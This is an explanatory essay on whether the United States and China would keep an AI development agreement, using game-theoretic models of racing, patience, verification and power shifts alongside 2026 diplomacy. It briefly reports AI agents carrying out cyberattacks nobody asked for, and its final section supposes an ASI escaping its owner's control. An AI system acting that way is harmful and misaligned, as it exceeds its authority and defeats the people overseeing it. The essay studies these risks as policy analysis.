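# Will countries keep an AI agreement? Incentives, patience and inequality in game-theoretic models

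## What it means for an AI agreement to be worth keeping

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which countries accept limits on how they develop advanced artificial intelligence, or undertake to develop it together. No world government can make a sovereign country comply, so each country that signs has to judge compliance worthwhile, both on the day it signs and on every later day. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to test whether compliance is worthwhile. Economists have applied it to environmental treaties since the early 1990s, and much of the theory relevant to AI agreements comes from their work. They rely on models partly because there are few agreements to study. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, counts two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and considers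 that too few to learn enough from. There is not yet any global agreement limiting advanced AI.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, and had published no binding limit on its development.

Pressure for a limit had grown over the autumn. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.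 According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf, a critic, also points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow.

Both governments were suspicious at first. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States.

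Trump and President Xi had nonetheless agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, more than two years after the last official one (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). That earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because an American team of technical experts faced a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

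Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 gave the new dialogue a formal basis. The Chinese foreign ministry's official text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". It sets the next exchange for November and also provides for a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House version is nearly identical, except that it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

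The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They still agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails" (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump called them "joint guardrails" and gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on his return that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).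 Neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### What an agreement could require

Countries give up little by maintaining a dialogue or a telephone line, so these arrangements are a poor test of whether a limit on development would last. Agreements that are harder to keep come in several kinds.

A pause would stop the training of models beyond some level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a slower pace, with companies still training models but taking the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. His November proposals for American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive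 self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems.

Countries could also pool their efforts in a joint project, or keep working separately while the country ahead (the leader) shares technology or its benefits with the country behind (the follower). Brookings wants the dialogue to address several issues that could form part of such a bargain, including openly released models, China's access to American models and American controls on chip exports. Campbell (2026) judges in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely, though narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks may be possible.

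Defection means any breach of the agreement, open or secret, and its form depends on the type of agreement. Under a pause, it is a hidden training run. In a joint project, it might be a laboratory withholding its best results from the other countries. In a sharing arrangement, it might be a leader cutting off access once the follower depends on it. The agreements also differ in how much a country would gain from a breach and how much it would lose afterwards, and those are the quantities that matter in what follows.

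### Joining and complying

An agreement is worth keeping only if each country does at least as well by joining as by staying out (the participation condition) and at least as well by complying as by breaking it (incentive compatibility).

Harstad distinguishes joining an agreement from complying with it for two reasons. First, a country decides whether to join at the beginning, but decides whether to comply every day. Second, other countries can see when a country stays out and adjust at once, but a country that joins and then cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Compliance can therefore be the harder test. Climate agreements provide examples of the gap between joining and complying. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol after signing it, and the United States left the Paris Agreement (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international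 environmental agreements and payoff allocation*).

Whether a country gains by joining an agreement depends on what happens if it refuses. Environmental economists usually assume that the remaining members carry on without it. An agreement is then stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Under this assumption, countries have a reason to stay out of a pollution agreement, since they get cleaner air without having to cut their own pollution, and in the standard models only two or three sign. Other economists assume that a single departure ends all cooperation, in which case an agreement among all countries can hold. This second assumption is more natural when there are only two countries, since neither is likely to restrain itself alone.

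Even so, the participation condition is a real constraint for the United States and China. Amodei presented pacing in September as attractive partly because it would not sacrifice the American lead, but from Beijing's perspective that is a defect. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington must be ready to use threats to bring about a mutual deal. If he is right about China, the same terms that make an agreement attractive to the leader keep the follower from signing, so there is no agreement to comply with.

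### Three senses of time consistency

An agreement is time-consistent if every party still prefers to keep it at each date after signing. Economists have used this and related terms for three different tests, and an AI agreement could fail any of them.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a plan consistent if its author would still choose the later steps when the time comes. Sensible plans often fail this test. A government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain may announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once houses are there, protecting them is the better policy, so people who foresee this build anyway. Suppose that a leader in AI promises to share a powerful model with a follower after the follower pauses development for two years. By then the follower has already done its part,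 and the leader may have nothing more to gain by sharing the model, so a follower that foresees this will not agree to pause.

An agreement also can't rely on threats that a country wouldn't carry out. Suppose a country threatens to answer a violation by ending all trade. If ending trade would hurt it more than letting the violation pass, the threat won't deter anyone who knows this. Game theorists rule out such bluffs by requiring each side's strategy to be a best reply from every point that play could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone complies. Strategies that meet this requirement form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

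In a game that repeats without end, many patterns of behaviour are subgame-perfect, both good and bad, and Harstad suggests that international talks can be understood as a way of settling on a good one. He also uses a narrower concept, Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which a country's choices depend only on things that affect payoffs from now on. In climate policy those are the stock of greenhouse gases and the capacity for green energy; in AI they might be chips and the capability of existing models. Countries then ignore who broke a promise last year. Without punishment for past conduct, there can be no self-enforcing agreement, which is one that lasts because the parties' own responses make breaking it unprofitable. Harstad notes that people in laboratory experiments often play this way when a game is dynamic and complex, which is a reason for caution about agreements that rely on elaborate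 schemes of retaliation.

The remaining sense comes from cooperative dynamic games, which ask how countries that work together over many years should divide the gains. Write Vᵢ(t) for what country i can still expect from date t onward if the agreement continues, and Wᵢ(t) for what it can expect if cooperation ends at t. The agreement passes if

Vᵢ(t) ≥ Wᵢ(t) for every country i and every date t.

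The schedule of benefits matters as much as the total. Suppose a three-year agreement is worth 6 to the follower, while racing is worth 1 a year. If the whole 6 arrives in the first year, the follower leaves at the start of the second, because it would get nothing more from the agreement and 2 from racing. If 2 arrives each year, the follower stays to the end, because the remaining benefits at the start of each year are 6, 4 and 2 from the agreement, against 3, 2 and 1 from racing. Leon Petrosjan and Georges Zaccour worked out a division of this sort in 2003, which Grabisch and colleagues summarise. It uses the Shapley value, which credits each country with its average contribution over all the orders in which the countries could have joined, and it spreads the shares over time so that no country wants to leave early.

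That result assumes that if any country deviates, all of them stop cooperating from that same date, so the deviating country gets no head start. This is a strong assumption, and it suits open withdrawal better than secret cheating. If a country can cheat unseen, even briefly, the calculation has to include what it gains before the others respond.

### One round of the game

The simplest version has two countries, A and B, and two choices, restrain or advance. A country receives T for advancing alone, C for mutual restraint, R for a mutual race, and S for restraining while the rival advances. The usual illustrative numbers are T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

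| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A advances | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by restraining. Advancing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore advance and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Any game with payoffs in this order, T > C > R > S, is called a prisoner's dilemma.

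Signing the agreement doesn't change the payoffs in the table. The agreement passes the participation test, since each country gets 3 from it and only 1 from a race, but it fails incentive compatibility, since a country can get 5 by breaking it while the other keeps it. Two governments could sincerely want the outcome, sign the agreement, and both break it soon after.

The numbers are not measurements. In a single round only their order matters, and nobody has established that the order is right for AI. The table also treats the countries as alike, but the United States and China differ.

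### When repetition makes compliance pay

Countries meet again, and that opens a way out. Suppose each follows a trigger strategy: restrain until someone defects, then race for ever. Suppose also that each side sees a defection after one round. (Slower detection makes compliance harder to sustain.)

Whether an agreement is worth keeping depends on how much a country values the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the country gives a payoff one period ahead compared with the same payoff today. If a period is one year and δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

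A country that complies for ever receives C in every round, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A country that defects today receives T once and R in every round after that:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold value of δ is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, where compliance and defection are each worth 6. At δ = 0.8, compliance is worth 15 and defection 9. At δ = 0.4, compliance is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

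The numerator, T − C, is the immediate gain from cheating. For the agreement to hold, this gain must be small compared with the C − R that the cheat loses in every later round. The payoff S does not appear in the formula because a country considering cheating first does not expect to be the victim. S does affect whether the punishment is credible. Once the rival is racing, racing back yields 1 and restraint yields 0, so a country would carry out the threat, and the strategies are subgame-perfect.

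That threat has a weakness the algebra doesn't show: after a breach, both countries get 1 a round when they could agree to start afresh and get 3. If each expects the other to forgive, the threat of an endless race won't deter either of them. Grabisch and colleagues caution more broadly that harsh and credible punishment, though an established result in the theory of endlessly repeated games, may not be easy to apply between states.

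Harstad explains that countries too impatient to sustain the best outcome may still be able to sustain a weaker agreement that improves on no cooperation. Suppose a modest slowdown is worth 2 to each country instead of 3, but cheating on it brings only 2.5, because the cheat gains a smaller lead over a rival that is still advancing. The threshold for δ then falls to 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33. Two governments with δ = 0.4 could keep the slowdown but not the pause.

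The derivation also assumes that every round is the same, so a country that finds compliance worthwhile at signing will find it worthwhile at every later date, which makes the agreement time-consistent. AI development may well violate this assumption. A country might come close to a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer punish it or catch up. If the prize for advancing alone rose from 5 to 9 as a result, the threshold would rise to 6 / 8, or 0.75. A country with δ = 0.6 that had not foreseen the change would comply for years and then break the agreement. If both countries foresaw it, the agreement would unravel sooner, because neither would have a reason to show restraint in the round before a certain breach, and therefore neither would have one in the round before that.

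### Temptation and doubt

The argument so far assumes that a country would prefer to advance alone. But if an uncontrolled AI system endangers the country that builds it as well as everybody else, winning the race could be worth less than mutual restraint. If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, since 3 beats 2, while advancing is still the best reply to an advance, since 1 beats 0. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race. The obstacle to mutual restraint, the better outcome, is doubt about whether the other side will hold back.

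Suppose a country believes its rival will restrain with probability p. Restraint then yields 3p on average, and advancing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is at least as good as advancing when p is at least one half. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, advancing yields 1 + 4p, which is always more than 3p, so no degree of confidence makes restraint the better choice.

In an assurance game, diplomacy that sets up a dialogue, an incident channel or an inspection can be enough, because a country that learns its rival means to hold back will want to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that learns this has more to gain from cheating, and inspection helps only if cheating is penalized when inspectors find it. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) said the two countries must overcome their distrust.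 That fits an assurance game but does not prove that they are in one, since rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also distrust each other and have more reason to.

Repetition makes the two games more alike. Suppose that δ = 0.8 in the original table and that each country chooses at the outset between the trigger strategy and advancing in every round. If both choose the trigger strategy, each receives 15. If only one does, it receives 4 and its rival receives 9. If both always advance, each receives 5. This is an assurance game, because each country does best by matching its rival's choice. A country this patient should choose the trigger strategy if it sees at least a one-in-seven chance that its rival will too. At δ = 0.5, the minimum from the formula, it would have to be certain.

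## The case that rivals will break any AI agreement

A trigger strategy deters a breach only if the injured country can still punish the other one afterwards. Sceptics of AI agreements doubt this would hold, because cheating might produce a breakthrough that puts the cheating country beyond punishment. They also point to older difficulties in arms control that would apply to AI even without such a breakthrough.

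### A race with a finish line

The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that agreements on fishing and climate change get easier to keep as the damage mounts. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, so the reward for cheating shrinks, and countries deal with each other often enough to punish cheats. Act65 expects neither to happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over most human mental work. The advantage of leading in AGI grows instead of shrinking, and on the most pessimistic view the race is a single round whose winner stays ahead for good. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could survive a first strike and retaliate, but a country might have no way to retaliate against a rival that controlled an AI far beyond human ability.

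The payoffs used earlier (C = 3, T = 5 and R = 1) give an idea of how much this matters. A country that breaks the agreement gets 5 in the first period. It then has a probability p of holding a decisive advantage, worth 10 in every later period. If the attempt fails, both countries race for ever. Expressed as averages per period, compliance is at least as good as a breach when

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[10p + (1 − p)R].

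With δ = 0.95, the right-hand side comes to 1.2 + 8.55p, which exceeds 3 once p passes about 21 per cent. The same country would have kept the original agreement easily, since that needed a δ of only 0.5. Greater patience barely helps:

| Discount factor (δ) | Highest p at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| Approaching 1 | 22% |

Patience normally favours compliance because the punishment for cheating comes later, but here the prize comes later too. When p is above 22 per cent, a country that breaches the agreement can expect to average more than 3 a period afterwards, so it will cheat even if it cares only about the long run. The agreement fails if this is true of either country.

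A prize of 10 is a strong assumption because two countries that both hold back get only 6 between them, so the winner would have to gain more than the loser's share. If the winner could take only that share, the prize would be 6, and the limit on p at δ = 0.95 would rise to 38 per cent.

The limit also rises if the winner may lose control of what it has built. With an even chance of losing control and ending up with nothing, the prize is worth 5 on average and the limit is 47 per cent. With a 70 per cent chance, the prize is worth no more than restraint, and breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the attempt is about 95 per cent certain to succeed. Models of shared disaster also count the harm to the other country. Act65 considers the risk of losing control the best reply to the pessimistic argument, but points out that the prize need not be real, as long as the people deciding whether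 to race believe in it.

Nobody knows the value of p. It depends on how long an advance stays secret and how quickly the rival can respond, so monitoring that revealed advances sooner would lower it.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, includes the danger of racing in its model's payoffs. Two identical countries choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c,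 which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected winnings and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which is the assurance game described earlier. Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain is then 2, and the outcome depends on whether c, the harm from the danger, is more or less than 2.

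| Outcome for one country | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep to the baseline (C) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (R) | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates (S) | 3 | 1 |

Despite the study's title, Abraham and colleagues conclude only that the United States and China are locked into a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both came to believe the opposite, cooperation could be stable, provided each could check what the other was doing. Shrinking the prize, which is the gap between A and B, has the same effect as increasing the danger.

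Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in both columns of the table because, by assumption, one country's acceleration creates all the danger and a second country's adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. If c were 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 3 by holding back and only 2 by accelerating. It would still accelerate if its rival held back. Each country would therefore want to do the opposite of the other, which would make this a game of chicken.

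In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and benefit from lesser AI in the meantime. To continue the example with c = 1, suppose that in a round without AGI each country gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Under a trigger strategy, holding back is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 50 per cent. This is because a country that cheats is punished only if AGI has not arrived first, which is less likely when AGI is close.

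Abraham and colleagues hold this chance constant, which they list as a limitation of the model. If the chance rises as research accumulates, an agreement could unravel in the way described earlier for a growing prize.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that can steer its companies. In practice, a government has to bind its own laboratories before it can make promises on their behalf. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warns that if even one major developer defected from an industry consensus, almost as much risk would remain (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

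*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves a similar conditional result for any number of players. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of a single round is for every player to defect. The proof is computer-checked, but it does not establish whether AI development has those payoffs. For that, the paper offers a qualitative argument and a rough index, which ranks AI as a harder problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan treats the possibility of lasting cooperation on AI under repeated play as a hypothesis still to be tested.

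### Promises from a country that is getting stronger

The models so far treat the two countries as equals until one of them wins. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) considers what happens when power shifts between states, gradually or suddenly. He tries to explain why states go to war when some settlement would leave both better off. Part of the answer is that a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now. It can promise generous terms, but its rival knows it will want to renegotiate once it is strong.

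In Powell's model two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period, so that the whole stream is worth V = 1 / (1 − δ). Each can fight to lock in a share, though fighting destroys part of the benefit. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising state and the declining state could expect from fighting. The rising state can offer all of today's benefit. It can't credibly offer any part of the future that it will by then be able to take by force. The declining state therefore fights at date t if

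M₂(t) > 1 + δ[V − M₁(t + 1)].

Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the benefit, and that the rising state's chance of winning a war will jump from 30 to 60 per cent next period and stay there. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a period. If it waits, it can have the whole benefit today, but afterwards the rising state will insist on at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which leaves 0.52. Waiting is worth an average of 0.544 a period at δ = 0.95, so the declining state fights, but 0.568 at δ = 0.9, so it settles.

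Patience thus makes a bargain harder to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An impatient state is easier to satisfy, because the rising state can make concessions to it today. For very patient states, bargaining is sure to break down if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefit that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys one fifth of the benefit, bargaining between such states is sure to break down when Δ exceeds 25 percentage points.

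Sudden shifts in power also explain two further problems. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives its rival that advantage, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. States may also bargain over something that itself confers power, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938 and the Golan Heights did in 1967. Powell builds on work by James Fearon, who found that states can avoid war over such concessions if each small one changes the balance of power only slightly. A concession that shifts the balance abruptly is much more dangerous.

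Advanced chips and access to leading models are plausibly concessions of this kind. A leader that sells chips to a rival in return for restraint also makes that rival stronger. But if AI systems speed up the leader's own research, the leader may be the rising power, and its promises to share are then the ones in doubt. Either country might respond by racing, sabotaging the other's projects or, in the extreme case, attacking while it still can.

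Powell's result requires a shift that is both large and fast. If the 30-point rise in the example came in two steps of 15 points, neither step would meet the condition for a breakdown. An agreement that slowed AI development could therefore make the promises in it easier to believe, if it also slowed the shift in power. The result also depends on how much fighting destroys. If fighting destroyed half of the benefit, no shift would be large enough to guarantee a breakdown. War between nuclear powers could easily be that destructive. Racing and sabotage look less destructive, so the argument gives more reason to expect those than to expect war, unless the race itself is dangerous enough to ruin the winner.

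### Inspection that reveals too much

If the worry is secret cheating, inspection is the obvious remedy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse it. In their model one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret effort produces the weapon, which then becomes public, and let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The arming state will comply if

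δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is the surplus the two states create by avoiding an arms race or a war. The monitoring state can offer most of it as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state gains from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The faster a state can arm and the more it gains by arming, the better the monitoring has to be.

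Coe and Vaynman show that the two sides could always make a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating. This holds even for a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the second state learns of the effort at once, and its response takes no longer than it would have without an agreement. The deal therefore leaves neither side militarily worse off, and both save the cost of arming.

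That seriously challenges the finish-line argument. In the earlier example, the cheating country had a chance at the prize because the other country kept holding back, not knowing it should stop. If monitoring removed that head start, cheating would differ little from an open race. However, the state that gives up a decisive weapon under the deal expects better terms in return.

Inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state is tempted to use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

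Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors could not establish that the weapons were gone without also learning how he was guarded, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The United States took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

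Negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

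AI has several of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off. They expect inspection to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian activity, and they consider cyber weapons a harder case than warships. The same data centre can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, notes that verification could require giving outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes, and that even the amount of computing used may be worth hiding. In September 2026, his colleague Scott Singer described the science of verification as nascent.

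The argument depends on inspectors being unable to see what they need without also seeing secrets. A device that could confirm the size of a training run without exposing the model would solve this problem for AI, as the factory sensor did for missiles. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring costs nothing to run, while some other models include its cost. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

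Detecting violations is of little use if nobody responds to them. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, contends that the United States is so anxious to protect the arms control process that it is reluctant to confront violations, and that it keeps its side of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). If that is right, a rival can give little weight to the punishment threatened in any trigger strategy. A second NIPP article maintains that China wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

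There is little evidence for the second claim, which is about motive. Beijing rejected the proposals for slowing down in September, though a government that hoped to profit by cheating on such an agreement would have had reason to accept them. The article also cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles as a precedent, but Coe and Vaynman's archival research suggests that British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. The worry about American resolve is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on what China intends.

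### Would anyone offer acceptable terms?

Leicht mainly argues that governments are unlikely to reach a meaningful agreement in the first place, because no large AI power has much reason to offer terms that the others could accept.

Most leading models come from the United States, which also controls much of the supply of chips. The US government could change how companies build or use AI mostly through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Leicht also thinks the United States has become less willing since the Cold War to make even small concessions to allies for the sake of a larger aim. He does not claim expertise on China's internal incentives, but thinks a Chinese-led scheme would fail without equally strong American support, because countries that joined it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have too little leverage, and the leading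 countries may suspect them of using an agreement to catch up.

His other objection is that governments disagree about how important AI is, and each will revise its view several times during the years a treaty takes to negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation and nearly failed when AI became politically prominent, because senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had made with other priorities in mind. In game-theoretic terms, a government's payoffs will probably change between the start of negotiations and the time when it must comply.

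Leicht makes an exception for narrow deals struck in response to a crisis or a mounting cost. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. The other is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which he accepts did not last.

The claim that Washington needs little from other countries holds only if the dangers it cares about come from American laboratories. American law can't stop a foreign laboratory from losing control of a system, or from releasing one that criminals then use against American hospitals. If those dangers are large, the United States has a reason to make concessions to China in return for limits on Chinese laboratories.

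Events in the autumn of 2026 support part of his argument. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within days the two governments had agreed on a channel for incidents, so a great power did offer terms that its rival would accept. But Washington gave up very little by making the offer, and it kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. In mid-September, Leicht and Singer found neither government willing to slow development, which would require both to give up a good deal. Singer thought China's refusal might change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

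## The case that a shared danger makes restraint pay

Singer remarked that evidence of catastrophic risk might change China's position. This rests on the wider argument that any country may hold back out of self-interest if winning the race could cause a disaster that destroys the winner too.

The severity of the disaster matters as much as its likelihood. In the finish-line example, losing control of the AI counted as 0, so a prize of 10 was worth more than mutual restraint until the chance of losing control reached 70 per cent. If a country counts that outcome as a loss of 60, a 10 per cent chance is enough, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, the value of mutual restraint.

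### One choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this idea in a model of two countries competing to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. Abraham and colleagues had already included a shared harm in their RAND model. Roussel and colleagues add a capability gap between the countries and let the harm exceed the whole value of winning.

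Each country chooses once, either to race or to pause and put maximum effort into safety. If the winner keeps control of its ASI, it gets 1 and the other country gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C. A winner that paused never loses control, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of doing so. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median forecast for human extinction is about 5 per cent but many respondents see at least a 10 per cent chance of some catastrophic outcome.

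A country's chance of winning depends on its lead, Δ, and on σ, which measures uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the racing country's chance of avoiding disaster, here 0.85. If the two countries are level and σ = 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

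Let q be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It will pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] (1 − e^(−B)) q − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] (e^B − 1) q − 1.

For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it is an assurance game. Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. The same formulas give the stable outcomes for unequal countries:

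| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Δ = 0) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the bottom row, the leader pauses because it is so likely to win that it gains little from taking risks. The follower can win only by cutting corners, so it races unless it considers the disaster very bad. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

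A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With W = 0.7, the thresholds for equal countries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about how to build ASI has a similar effect, because neither country can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A lower estimate of the danger makes mutual restraint harder. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the lower threshold for equal countries would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

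When both countries observe a "moratorium" in this model, one of them still wins, but does so safely. With W = 1 the other gets nothing, so a follower with a 12 per cent chance of winning has an expected payoff of only 0.12 from a joint pause. The result is therefore better evidence for careful development than for an indefinite ban.

Roussel and colleagues list several other limits. The model has only two players and a single round, each government acts as one decision-maker, and both know how far apart they are. C is the true cost of losing control, but governments act on the cost they perceive. They expect that in a version with many rounds, a country would pause only until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. A rival that foresaw this might not wait that long.

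### The race as a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to build ASI is extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race are true. These are that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack data centres before the project is finished, or to steal the results. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. It would have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its owner did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy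 it was meant to protect.

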